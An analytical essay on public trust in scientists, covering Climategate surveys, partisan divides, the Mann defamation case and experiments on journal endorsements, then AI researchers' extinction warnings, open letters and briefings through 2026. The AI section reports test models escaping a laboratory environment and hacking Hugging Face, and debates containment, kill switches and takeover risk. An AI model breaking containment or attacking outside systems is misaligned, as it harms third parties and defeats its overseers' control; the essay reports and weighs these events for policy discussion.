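Asking people whether a scandal changed their minds can exaggerate its effect, because people who already distrusted scientists may report a loss of trust to express disapproval. Answers to a Stanford survey about another controversy suggest that this happens. In December 2009 critics publicised errors in the IPCC's 2007 report, including a wrong date for the melting of Himalayan glaciers. In June 2010 a quarter of Americans remembered hearing about mistakes in the report, and 19 percent of those, or about 5 percent of all Americans, could recall any detail. Yet 13 percent said that IPCC reports should not be trusted, so most of them must have judged the reports without remembering what the mistakes were.

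The Yale and George Mason researchers surveyed people roughly six weeks after the leak, while it was still in the news. By June 2010, when Stanford ran its survey, many people had forgotten the details. The Russell inquiry had not yet reported, so its verdict cannot explain why Stanford's respondents gave mild answers.

Maibach, Witte and Wilson found a similar pattern among American television weather forecasters, who often explain climate science to viewers. They invited all the broadcast members of two professional associations to take part in a survey in January and February 2010, and 571 answered at least some questions. Among those who had followed the story, 42 percent said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, and 2 percent said it had made them more certain that it was. The 42 percent made up about a third of everyone who took part.

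Forecasters' answers varied with their existing views. Among those who followed the story, 57 percent of conservatives, 43 percent of moderates and 15 percent of liberals said it had made them more certain that warming was not happening. So did 74 percent of those who did not believe in warming when they took the survey. The story probably only gave some of these people another reason for what they already thought. But 25 percent of those who believed in warming also said the story had pushed them towards doubt, which is better evidence that the emails themselves had some effect. Forecasters with stricter professional qualifications reacted much like the rest.

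Forecasters who had followed the story of the leaked emails gave climate scientists an average of 2.8 out of four for trust, compared with 3.2 among those who had not. They also gave the mainstream news media 1.7, compared with 2.1. The gap was 0.4 points in both cases, although the news media had not written the emails, so forecasters who distrusted institutions in general may have paid more attention to the scandal. Maibach, Witte and Wilson acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the story lowered trust or distrust led people to follow the story.

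They also warned that they might have measured the effect at its peak. They expected it to fade once inquiries had cleared the scientists, unless campaigners kept the controversy alive. The Stanford figures fit a temporary effect, since trust was no lower in 2020 than in 2006. But gains among liberals could hide lasting losses among conservatives, and two figures 14 years apart cannot show how far trust fell in between. The surveys therefore support a real but limited immediate loss of trust, and give little reason to think Americans' overall trust stayed lower for long.

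### Advocacy or private conduct

The most damaging emails were about data, journals and the drafting of a report. Jones had not asked anyone to adopt a carbon tax, and he disliked arguing in public. In 1999 he wrote that he had "little regard for the Web" and preferred to ignore sceptics until they published in journals. In 2009 he complained about "science by blog sites". In that respect he behaved much like the pure scientist in Pielke's scheme, but this did not protect him, because scientists who never recommend a policy can still damage their field by refusing to share data.

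Opponents of advocacy can answer that the emails show the bias they fear. Jones withheld data from McIntyre partly because he thought McIntyre would "distort and misuse" it, and he wrote that the sceptics were "fighting a losing battle". He seems to have treated a scientific dispute as a contest that his side had to win. Ulf Büntgen's argument that scientists should have no stake in their results applies to a researcher who thinks this way, whether or not he campaigns. Other emails suggest the opposite. In 2006 Briffa urged a colleague working on the IPCC report not to "over egg the pudding" and not to let others push them beyond what they knew to be right.

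A scientist can also have a stake in a result for reasons unrelated to policy. Jones had spent about 25 years on his data, and Mann's best-known work was under attack. Researchers in fields with no political importance also defend their work fiercely. Russell and colleagues thought much of the behaviour was typical of heavily contested science, and took advice on this from the editor of the medical journal The Lancet.

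The political importance of climate change turned the quarrel into a scandal. Few newspapers would have reported a dispute over tree rings if governments had not been about to negotiate emissions cuts. But scientists could not have removed the political pressure by staying neutral, because climate research affects fuel prices and industry even when scientists recommend nothing.

The contrast between public neutrality and private partisanship may have worsened the harm. The IPCC promises neutral reports, and one of its leading authors had written privately about excluding his opponents' papers. In Rabinovich's experiment, trust fell when a message did not match the aim people expected of scientists. If the public reacted to the emails the same way, part of the damage came from the expectation of neutrality, and the emails would have revealed less about a scientist who had openly stated her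 views. But openness about values would not have excused the deleted emails.

The surveys can't separate these explanations, because none of the researchers reported asking people whether they objected to secrecy, to bias or to the scientists' politics. An experiment could separate them by having people read about a scientist who either recommends a carbon tax or recommends nothing, and who either publishes her data or refuses to share it. If refusing to share data reduced readers' trust much more than recommending the tax did, the leak would be weak evidence against advocacy.

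Neither British report on the emails asked scientists to withdraw from public life. Russell and colleagues urged all scientists to learn to explain their work to the public, and said the Climatic Research Unit should publish enough information with each paper for others to reproduce the results. The House of Commons committee asked climate scientists to release their raw data and computer code, but noted that including these in papers was not standard practice in the field at the time. In July 2011 the University of East Anglia released almost all the station data behind the unit's temperature record, after the Information Commissioner ruled against it over an earlier request for data.

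Russell and colleagues recommended that Britain consider a rule like the American one for federally funded research, which requires scientists to release the data needed to check their findings but protects drafts and messages between colleagues. Under such a rule, critics could have had the list of weather stations years earlier but would have had no right to read Jones's emails.

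## Political division as a rival explanation for distrust

Conservative Americans lost more trust in climate scientists than other Americans did after the 2009 email leak, and they thought worse of scientists after the 2017 March for Science. Opponents of advocacy can blame scientists for taking sides, but conservatives might have come to distrust climate scientists even if none had ever recommended a policy. Climate research gives governments a reason to regulate industry, which many conservatives oppose, and politicians and commentators they trust have attacked the research for decades. If those pressures explain most of the distrust, scientists who stay out of policy arguments lose influence without gaining much trust.

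### Trust around the world

Most people trust climate scientists at least moderately. *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.50 for climate scientists and 3.62 for scientists in general, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. People trusted climate scientists less than scientists in general in 43 countries and more in six, with no reliable difference in the other 19.

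The gap is small enough that it could come partly from the questions asked. The researchers measured trust in scientists with 12 questions and trust in climate scientists with only one. Trust in climate scientists was lower than ratings of scientists' honesty and expertise, but higher than ratings of scientists' openness to feedback and willingness to be transparent. A different mix of questions might have widened the gap or removed it.

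Older people, people on the political right and people with populist attitudes towards science trusted climate scientists less, and each of these traits was more strongly linked to distrust of climate scientists than to distrust of scientists in general. But the link with politics varied greatly between countries. Right-leaning views had a more negative link with trust in climate scientists than with trust in scientists in general in 28 countries, and a more positive one in 16. Omid Ghasemi, who led the study, told Scimex, a science news service, that the attitudes of political leaders might explain these differences better than people's own politics.

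Remsö, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology*, found a similar pattern among 10,641 people in 26 countries. According to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum*, the share who trusted climate scientists ranged from 58 percent in North America to 84 percent in South Asia. Right-leaning people trusted them less in 22 countries, while left-leaning people trusted them less in China and Indonesia. In Egypt and Georgia, trust did not differ by political leaning. The participants were mostly young, and educated women were overrepresented, so the percentages are only a rough guide to whole populations.

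The physics of warming is the same in Indonesia as in the United States, so the findings alone cannot make right-leaning people distrustful. Something local must connect the findings to politics. Remsö and colleagues found that ideology mattered more to trust in English-speaking countries, and also in richer and more democratic ones. Party conflict and well-funded campaigns against climate policy could explain this, but so could advocacy, because scientists in rich democracies are unusually free to write opinion pieces, testify and block roads. Neither team measured how much scientists advocate in each country.

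Results from China are hard to reconcile with the view that involvement in policy always reduces trust. People there trusted climate scientists much more than scientists in general. Ghasemi and colleagues link this to strong public support for national climate policies and to climate scientists' perceived role in advancing them. Chinese respondents may be reluctant to criticise experts associated with the government, but the result still fits the view that recommending a policy does little harm to trust when the audience already favours it.

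### The American trend

The General Social Survey has asked Americans since the 1970s how much confidence they have in the people running the scientific community. *Larregue’s Critique of Cofnas et al. (2017)* gives the shares who answered "a great deal":

| | 1974 | 2010 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 49% | 38% | −11 |
| Moderates | 45% | 40% | −5 |
| Liberals | 48% | 50% | +2 |

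Conservatives' confidence fell steadily over these years, so the decline began well before Hansen's Senate testimony in 1988. Climate advocacy can't have started it, though it might have prolonged it.

In a reply to a critic, Nathan Cofnas and his colleagues suggest that scientific institutions caused the decline through other kinds of liberal activism, such as misrepresenting research in testimony to Congress or in court briefs. They point out that conservatives have lost trust in some kinds of scientist and not in others. *A four-level model of political polarization over science* describes an earlier study that also found differences between fields. Conservatives had less trust than liberals in fields that study how industry harms health and the environment, while liberals had less trust than conservatives in fields that develop new products and methods for industry. The paper suggests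 a different reason, that people distrust research that threatens an economic system they want to defend. But scientists who study pollution may also be more likely to campaign, so the pattern alone does not show whether people are reacting to the activism or to the threat to that system.

*Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science* reports no solid evidence that scientists distort research for liberal ends. It cites a test in psychology, a field with few conservatives, which found that studies with liberal conclusions were as likely to replicate as studies with conservative ones. Voters may suspect bias anyway. The share of conservative Republicans who saw scientists as liberal rose from 28 percent in 2009 to 42 percent in 2014, before the March for Science and before leading journals endorsed Joe Biden in 2020.

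Trust split by party later than it split by ideology. M. Anthony Mills and Price St. Clair report in *The Strange New Politics of Science* (Issues in Science and Technology) that Republicans had more confidence in science than Democrats until about 2000 and fell behind them around 2008, roughly a year before the emails leaked. The gap grew sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic. Between 2018 and 2021, Republicans' trust fell by 10 points and Democrats' rose by 11. In 2024, 76 percent of Americans still had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, but Republicans were 22 points behind Democrats. Much of this recent divide concerns vaccines and public health officials, so it is poor evidence about climate scientists in particular.

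Mills and St. Clair think that people on the right became distrustful, and also that distrustful people moved to the right. Suppose there are 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, and half of each group trusts scientists. If ten trusting Republicans become Democrats and ten distrustful Democrats become Republicans, trust falls to 40 percent among Republicans and rises to 60 percent among Democrats. Surveys would then show a 20-point gap even though nobody had changed their mind about scientists. The General Social Survey interviews mostly different people each time, so it cannot show how much of the change came from people switching parties.

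Evidence on religion suggests that the American pattern is partly local. White evangelicals are among the Americans least confident in scientists, but in the 51 countries where Ghasemi and colleagues could control for politics and other differences, people who were more religious trusted climate scientists slightly more.

### Party leaders and the media

Most people learn about climate research from news reports and politicians, so a party leader who mocks it can lower trust in scientists even when they have said nothing new. Jay Hmielowski and colleagues tested part of this in *An attack on science?* (2014), using surveys of the same Americans in 2008 and 2011. Conservative media use was linked to lower trust in scientists, which in turn was linked to greater doubt about global warming. People who used other news media tended to trust scientists more. Surveying the same people twice gives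 better evidence than comparing different people, but climate scientists' emails were leaked between the two surveys, and conservative outlets may have mainly spread that news rather than created new distrust.

Politicians who support climate action can also drive opponents away. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined American news coverage and concluded that Republican voters became more sceptical partly in reaction to Democratic politicians' messages about climate change. If so, a Republican who heard Al Gore call for emissions cuts might have turned against the science because of Gore. This weakens the charge that scientists' advocacy caused the distrust, though not completely, because a scientist who appears beside a politician helps to connect the research with the politician's party.

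Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that leaders in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia have encouraged distrust of climate scientists, and that fossil fuel interests have spread misinformation. They also suggest that right-leaning people may distrust climate scientists who seem to advocate values opposed to their own. The researchers did not test any of these explanations, and all of them could be true.

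### Scientists attacked for their findings

Benjamin Santer, a climate scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was the lead author of a chapter in the IPCC's 1995 report on whether people had already changed the climate. At a meeting in Madrid that November, governments approved a summary containing the finding of "a discernible human influence". Santer then revised the chapter to answer reviewers' comments.

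In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC chapter's authors in the Wall Street Journal of corrupting peer review. He objected that they had removed sentences expressing doubt that anyone had detected a human influence on the climate. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for fossil fuel and other companies, made similar accusations. Santer and 40 other scientists replied that the IPCC's rules required them to respond to reviewers and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. The IPCC's leaders defended Santer.

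Although Santer had stayed neutral about policy, critics attacked a finding and the way he had edited the text behind it, less than a month before governments were due to resume negotiations. They did not accuse him of promoting a tax or a treaty. Few people outside the dispute had heard of him, however, so the episode is weak evidence about public trust.

Michael Mann became much better known. In 1998 and 1999 he and two colleagues published a graph of reconstructed Northern Hemisphere temperatures that showed a slow cooling over about 900 years, then a steep rise in the twentieth century. People called it the "hockey stick" for its shape. The IPCC displayed it prominently in 2001, and critics soon attacked its statistics. In 2006 a panel of the US National Research Council had high confidence that recent decades were warmer than any similar period in the previous 400 years. It had less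 confidence in estimates for earlier centuries, but found Mann's conclusion about the past thousand years plausible. A team led by the statistician Edward Wegman, working for a Republican congressman, agreed with the critics about the statistics. The inquiries that followed the email leak found no misuse of data by Mann, according to Fortune (2024).

In 2012 Rand Simberg, writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group, compared Mann to Jerry Sandusky, a Penn State football coach convicted of child sexual abuse. Simberg wrote that Mann had "molested and tortured data". Mark Steyn repeated the comparison on the website of the magazine National Review and called Mann's research "fraudulent". Mann sued both writers and their publishers for defamation. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Mann v. National Review, Inc*, an appeals court held that a reasonable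 jury could find the accusations false and malicious, and in 2019 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the case raised questions central to free speech.

The trial judge dismissed the claims against the publishers in 2021. In February 2024 a jury found both writers liable. It awarded Mann one dollar in compensation from each, plus punitive damages of $1,000 from Simberg and $1 million from Steyn. In March 2025 the judge, Alfred Irving, upheld the verdict against Steyn but cut his punitive damages to $5,000.

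Irving also sanctioned Mann that month, ruling that he and his lawyers had acted in bad faith. The lawyers had shown the jury a chart that included $9,713,924 in lost grant funding, although they had earlier corrected the figure to $112,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Mann as saying that neither he nor his lawyers did anything wrong. In January 2026 Irving refused to reconsider and set the penalty at about $28,000. He had separately ordered Mann to pay about $477,000 in legal fees to Simberg and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sanctions Award to Defendants in Mann v. Steyn Defamation Case* (2026), National Review waived a further $530,000 when Mann dropped his appeal against it.

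If these orders stand, Mann will receive about $6,000 and owe about $505,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he intended to challenge both the fees and the reduced damages. *Mann v. Steyn* (2026), published on the conservative news site Hot Air, describes the January order as apparently the last ruling needed before the appeals. The jury decided whether the writers had defamed Mann, not whether his reconstruction was accurate, and the sanctions concern his conduct in court.

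Mann's critics first attacked him over a graph, and he later became an outspoken campaigner for climate policy. People who distrust him now might be thinking of the graph, the campaigning or the court case. His career also shows that attacks can lead to advocacy as well as result from it, since a scientist whom politicians have accused of fraud has an obvious reason to start arguing with them.

### When scientists take a party's side

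The best evidence that scientists can damage trust through their own conduct comes from experiments on open partisanship. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang of Stanford University tested how the journal's endorsement of Joe Biden affected trust among 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang analysed the 3,885 people who preferred Biden or Trump.

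The table shows how much the endorsement changed each group's answers, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a change that chance would rarely produce.

| | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85* | +0.11* |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63* | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13* | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16* | +0.02 |
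| Human-caused climate change is real | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The loss of trust also affected which articles people asked for. Zhang offered participants a choice of sources for articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37 percent of those who had read about the redesign asked for Nature's articles, against about 23 percent of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement did not noticeably change opinions of Biden or Trump.

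Trust in scientists in general fell between a sixth and a quarter as much as trust in Nature. People may see a famous journal, but not a single professor, as representing science. Zhang tested only one message and did not follow participants afterwards, so the effect may have faded. The message also combined an endorsement with criticism of Trump, and Zhang could not tell whether the criticism alone would have lowered trust as much.

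Trump supporters who had not expected Nature to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. People who already think of scientists as partisan have less trust to lose, so a journal risks losing more trust when people consider it neutral. Pielke describes three later experiments, with 6,281 participants, on several journals' endorsements in the 2020 and 2024 elections. Participants who read extracts from the endorsements trusted science as an institution less than those who read only a neutral description of the journal.

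Individual scientists take political positions far more often than journals do. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) examined the Twitter posts of about 98,000 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44 percent had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 percent of other American users. The researchers then asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose political posts were based on real ones. The table compares each kind of academic with a politically neutral one.

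| Academic's posts | Credibility | Willingness to read their opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave similar results. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic academics about equally and Republican academics lower. Republicans preferred moderately Republican academics and rated Democratic academics lower. Left-leaning climate scientists are therefore likely to be rated only modestly lower on average, but mainly by Republicans, the audience they have most trouble reaching.

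Another of their experiments supports the rival explanation. The researchers varied whether an economist posted politically charged research, signalled a political affiliation, or did both. Republicans found economists less credible when the research conflicted with Republican politics, and even less credible when the economists also signalled a left-leaning affiliation. Some readers apparently judge a scientist less credible because of a finding alone, as critics did with Santer.

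### How much advocacy could explain

Among participants in Zhang's experiment who had not read about the journal's presidential endorsement, Trump supporters rated American scientists' impartiality 0.94 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did. Reading about the endorsement widened that gap by about 0.18, so the existing gap was roughly five times as large as the effect of one openly partisan act by a prominent journal. Years of smaller partisan acts might have helped to build the gap, but so might years of broadcasts hostile to scientists, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

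The international surveys cannot show the order of events either, because both teams questioned people only once. Distrust could have followed advocacy in some countries, while in others scientists could have started to campaign because politicians were already ignoring or attacking them. Either sequence would produce the same correlation between ideology and trust.

The American record is more useful because it includes dates. Conservatives were losing confidence in science before climate scientists became prominent advocates, and Santer's critics attacked him over a finding. Political division would therefore probably have reached climate science even without advocates. Advocates can still reduce trust, however. Zhang and Alabrese randomly assigned what people read, and open partisanship reduced trust among opponents. Most climate advocacy is milder than endorsing a candidate, and whether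 a call for a carbon tax sounds partisan to a Republican depends on what party leaders have already said about the tax.

Political division may therefore cause distrust by itself and also make advocacy more damaging to trust. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to survey the same people for several years, both in countries where parties agree about climate policy and in countries where they do not, and record what local scientists said in public. If trust fell after scientists began to advocate even where the parties agreed, opponents of advocacy would have much better evidence than they have now.

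## AI researchers' extinction warnings and testimony

AI researchers now face much the same choice as climate scientists about whether to advocate publicly. Since 2023 some of the best known have warned that the technology they helped create could wipe out humanity. They fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to control it. They have signed open letters and testified to legislators, and a few have resigned. Some of their statements warn of a danger and others recommend a policy, and news reports have often confused the two.

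### The 2023 letters and testimony

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter recommended a specific policy, and the laboratories did not adopt it.

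That May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a 22-word sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, more than 350 people signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

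The sentence names a danger and ranks it, but recommends no specific action. Someone who wanted to ban advanced AI could sign it, as could someone who only wanted more money for safety research. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders and said that many people in the field shared these worries privately. A short text without a policy suited that purpose but gave governments little guidance.

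Two of the signatories testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, asked for national and international regulation, and for more research on making AI safe and on defences against dangerous systems. Stuart Russell, a co-author of a standard AI textbook, wanted developers to recall systems that broke the rules, and wanted a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself. Both went further than Hansen, who in 1988 asked senators only for better models and more observations.

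### Red lines, a ban and a request for brakes

In September 2025 about 200 people, including former presidents and ministers, called for international "red lines" on AI. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, they wanted rules against the most dangerous uses of AI and the most dangerous behaviour by AI systems, such as replicating themselves without human intervention. They suggested that international forums endorse the rules by 2026 and that governments later negotiate a binding treaty, but did not demand specific next steps.

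A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described this as a call to suspend work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term many people use for AI at about the human level, so its readers might think the signatories wanted to stop much more research than they did. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reported more than 850 signatories and described a "global slowdown", a phrase that might leave readers unaware that the signatories wanted a ban.

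In July 2026, employees of the AI companies made a more cautious request in *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

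*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatories at launch, and others signed later. The signatories included ordinary staff and senior people, among them Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The week before the launch, OpenAI had disclosed that test models had escaped from a laboratory environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

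CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported the statement as a call by staff for the government to slow AI development, but the signatories had asked only for the means to do so. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* described this as the ability to brake if necessary, and noted that the signatories disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought the world had to coordinate to slow down "to survive". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

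The signatories also left out the word "extinction". The blogger thezvi strongly supported the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted the omission among its strengths, because people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that many employees want governments to prepare, but much weaker evidence that they expect catastrophe or want to slow down now.

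OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably, which required little of them because the signatories had asked the government, not the companies, to act. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

### Resignations and a closed briefing

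Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said many colleagues privately feared that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

Several researchers then spoke under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, said the risk from present models was low but put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Neel Nanda, who still worked there, put the chance of extinction at 10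 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace.

Hinton had taken a similar step in 2023, when he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. On 16 September 2026 he briefed members of Congress at a meeting organised by Senator Bernie Sanders. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists two other speakers, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. It was a private meeting, not a hearing, and according to the Greek news report *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026) there were no minutes or sworn testimony. Historians have mainly Hinton's remarks to reporters afterwards,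 whereas they can read exactly what Hansen told senators in 1988.

NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. He said forecasts of superintelligence had shortened from decades to a few years, and called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl". AI was now designing better AI, he said, and would get out of control unless people slowed down. Reporters did not quote him calling for any particular law.

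Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator set rules. Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the 22-word sentence in 2023, was co-sponsoring a narrower bill. It would require developers of powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down and would let the government order a shutdown, much as Russell had recommended.

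Sanders invited both parties, but SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a South Korean report, names Senator John Kennedy as the only Republican who came. Kennedy said that even a 1 percent chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species was worth taking seriously. The formula for when to warn implies that acting on a 1 percent chance makes sense if missing the danger would be more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would accept that ratio for human extinction, and probably a ratio of 10,000, which would make the exact probability hardly matter. The same reasoning could justify drastic action against almost any imagined catastrophe, so the quality of the evidence still matters.

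### The October 2026 letter on containment

On 13 October 2026 around 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, made their own proposal. They were concerned with AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports their main requests:

- Developers should at first test frontier models, the most advanced ones, on computers with no connection to outside networks, and under independent oversight.
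- Organisations that build or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strict containment standards immediately.
- An international body should set standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of serious incidents, which it should eventually make public.

The scientists thought voluntary commitments, such as those six companies had made in a White House accord the previous month, were not enough. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) that the scientists were concerned about models breaking containment during tests and had consulted people in both AI and computer security.

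People can support these measures without believing that AI threatens human extinction, because AI models have already broken into other organisations' computers. The scientists conceded that ordinary security could have prevented some of these incidents, which they called "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

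Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not an existential risk. He and the signatories partly agree about what happened and disagree mainly about what it implies. A weak test environment is an engineering failure, but it did not make the models attack Hugging Face. Such behaviour matters more as models become more capable, though it does not show that a future model could kill everyone.

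### Objections to the warnings

Some researchers think extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Popular Science in 2023 that hypothetical dangers distracted the public and regulators from concrete ones, including exploited labour, stolen data and algorithms that treat people unfairly. Hendrycks replied that it would be equally reckless to focus only on present harms or to ignore them.

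Baker assumes that extinction and present harms compete for a fixed amount of attention. They may compete in a short hearing or a crowded legislative timetable, but some measures, such as a registry of AI incidents, would help with both. Baker's objection therefore applies more to the 22-word sentence, which mentions only extinction, than to the October letter.

Baker also called the 2023 sentence "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" before a fight they don't intend to have. A company that says its product could end the world also implies that the product is very powerful, which may attract investors.

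Critics also suspect companies of wanting rules that protect them from competitors. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, describes the worry that such rules would favour the largest firms. If a compliance programme cost every developer 10 million dollars a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company earning 10 billion, but twice the revenue of a start-up earning 5 million. LeCun thinks centralised control of AI is the biggest danger, because people will get most of their information through AI. Other governments can suspect the companies too, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* says that China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

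Self-interest explains why a chief executive would sign a warning better than it explains why a researcher would resign. Coxon gave up his job, Hinton gave up his at Google, and Bengio is an academic. Some of them may gain fame or influence, but they are unlikely to gain from selling more AI. A motive also does not settle whether a warning is true, because a company could exaggerate a real danger.

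The claim that the warnings go beyond the evidence is harder to answer. On 21 September 2026, members of the International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises the United Nations, spoke in New York. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that when a journalist asked about Coxon's statement, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that scientists should work out what they know and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, said people talked about AI either as certain doom or as unimportant, while the truth was more nuanced.

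Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, separated what scientists know about the risks from what they can "plausibly extrapolate", on which experts still disagree. He warned that when one side shouts, "someone else can also shout very loudly". He wanted a rational global discussion that covered both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

Bengio had signed the extinction sentence in 2023. Signing it is compatible with his advice, since someone can think extinction is possible and still want people to say how uncertain it is. But the 22-word sentence did not express any uncertainty, so readers could not tell whether a signatory thought the risk was 1 percent or 50 percent. The October letter, which Bengio signed three weeks after the panel met, fits his advice better because it starts from incidents that had happened.

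Hubinger also distinguished present models from future ones, but his figure of more than 10 percent is a personal judgement. When Hansen claimed 99 percent confidence, he could compare measured warming with measured variation, whereas AI researchers have no record of earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Two well-informed researchers can reach very different estimates from the same test results, and neither can yet show that the other is wrong. A researcher who gives a number should therefore explain the steps behind it, including how an AI system would get the means to kill people and why nobody would stop it.

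### What AI researchers at large think

Researchers who sign letters or resign are not a random sample of their profession. Surveys reach more people, but they have produced very different headlines, largely because their questions differed.

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey in 2023. It invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals, and 2,778 replied, or about one in seven. AI Impacts asked them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half of those who answered put the chance at 5 percent or more. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, reports that between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending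 on how the question was worded, thought the chance was above about 10 percent.

Campaigners tend to quote the higher figures. In TVW's programme, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence with current methods, said the median researcher saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The median was 10 percent only under the question wording that produced the highest answers. That question also covered disempowerment, so a respondent who expected people to survive under the control of machines could have given the same answer as one who expected everyone to die.

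Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. He said almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted researchers to analyse each risk carefully and did not think most respondents had done so.

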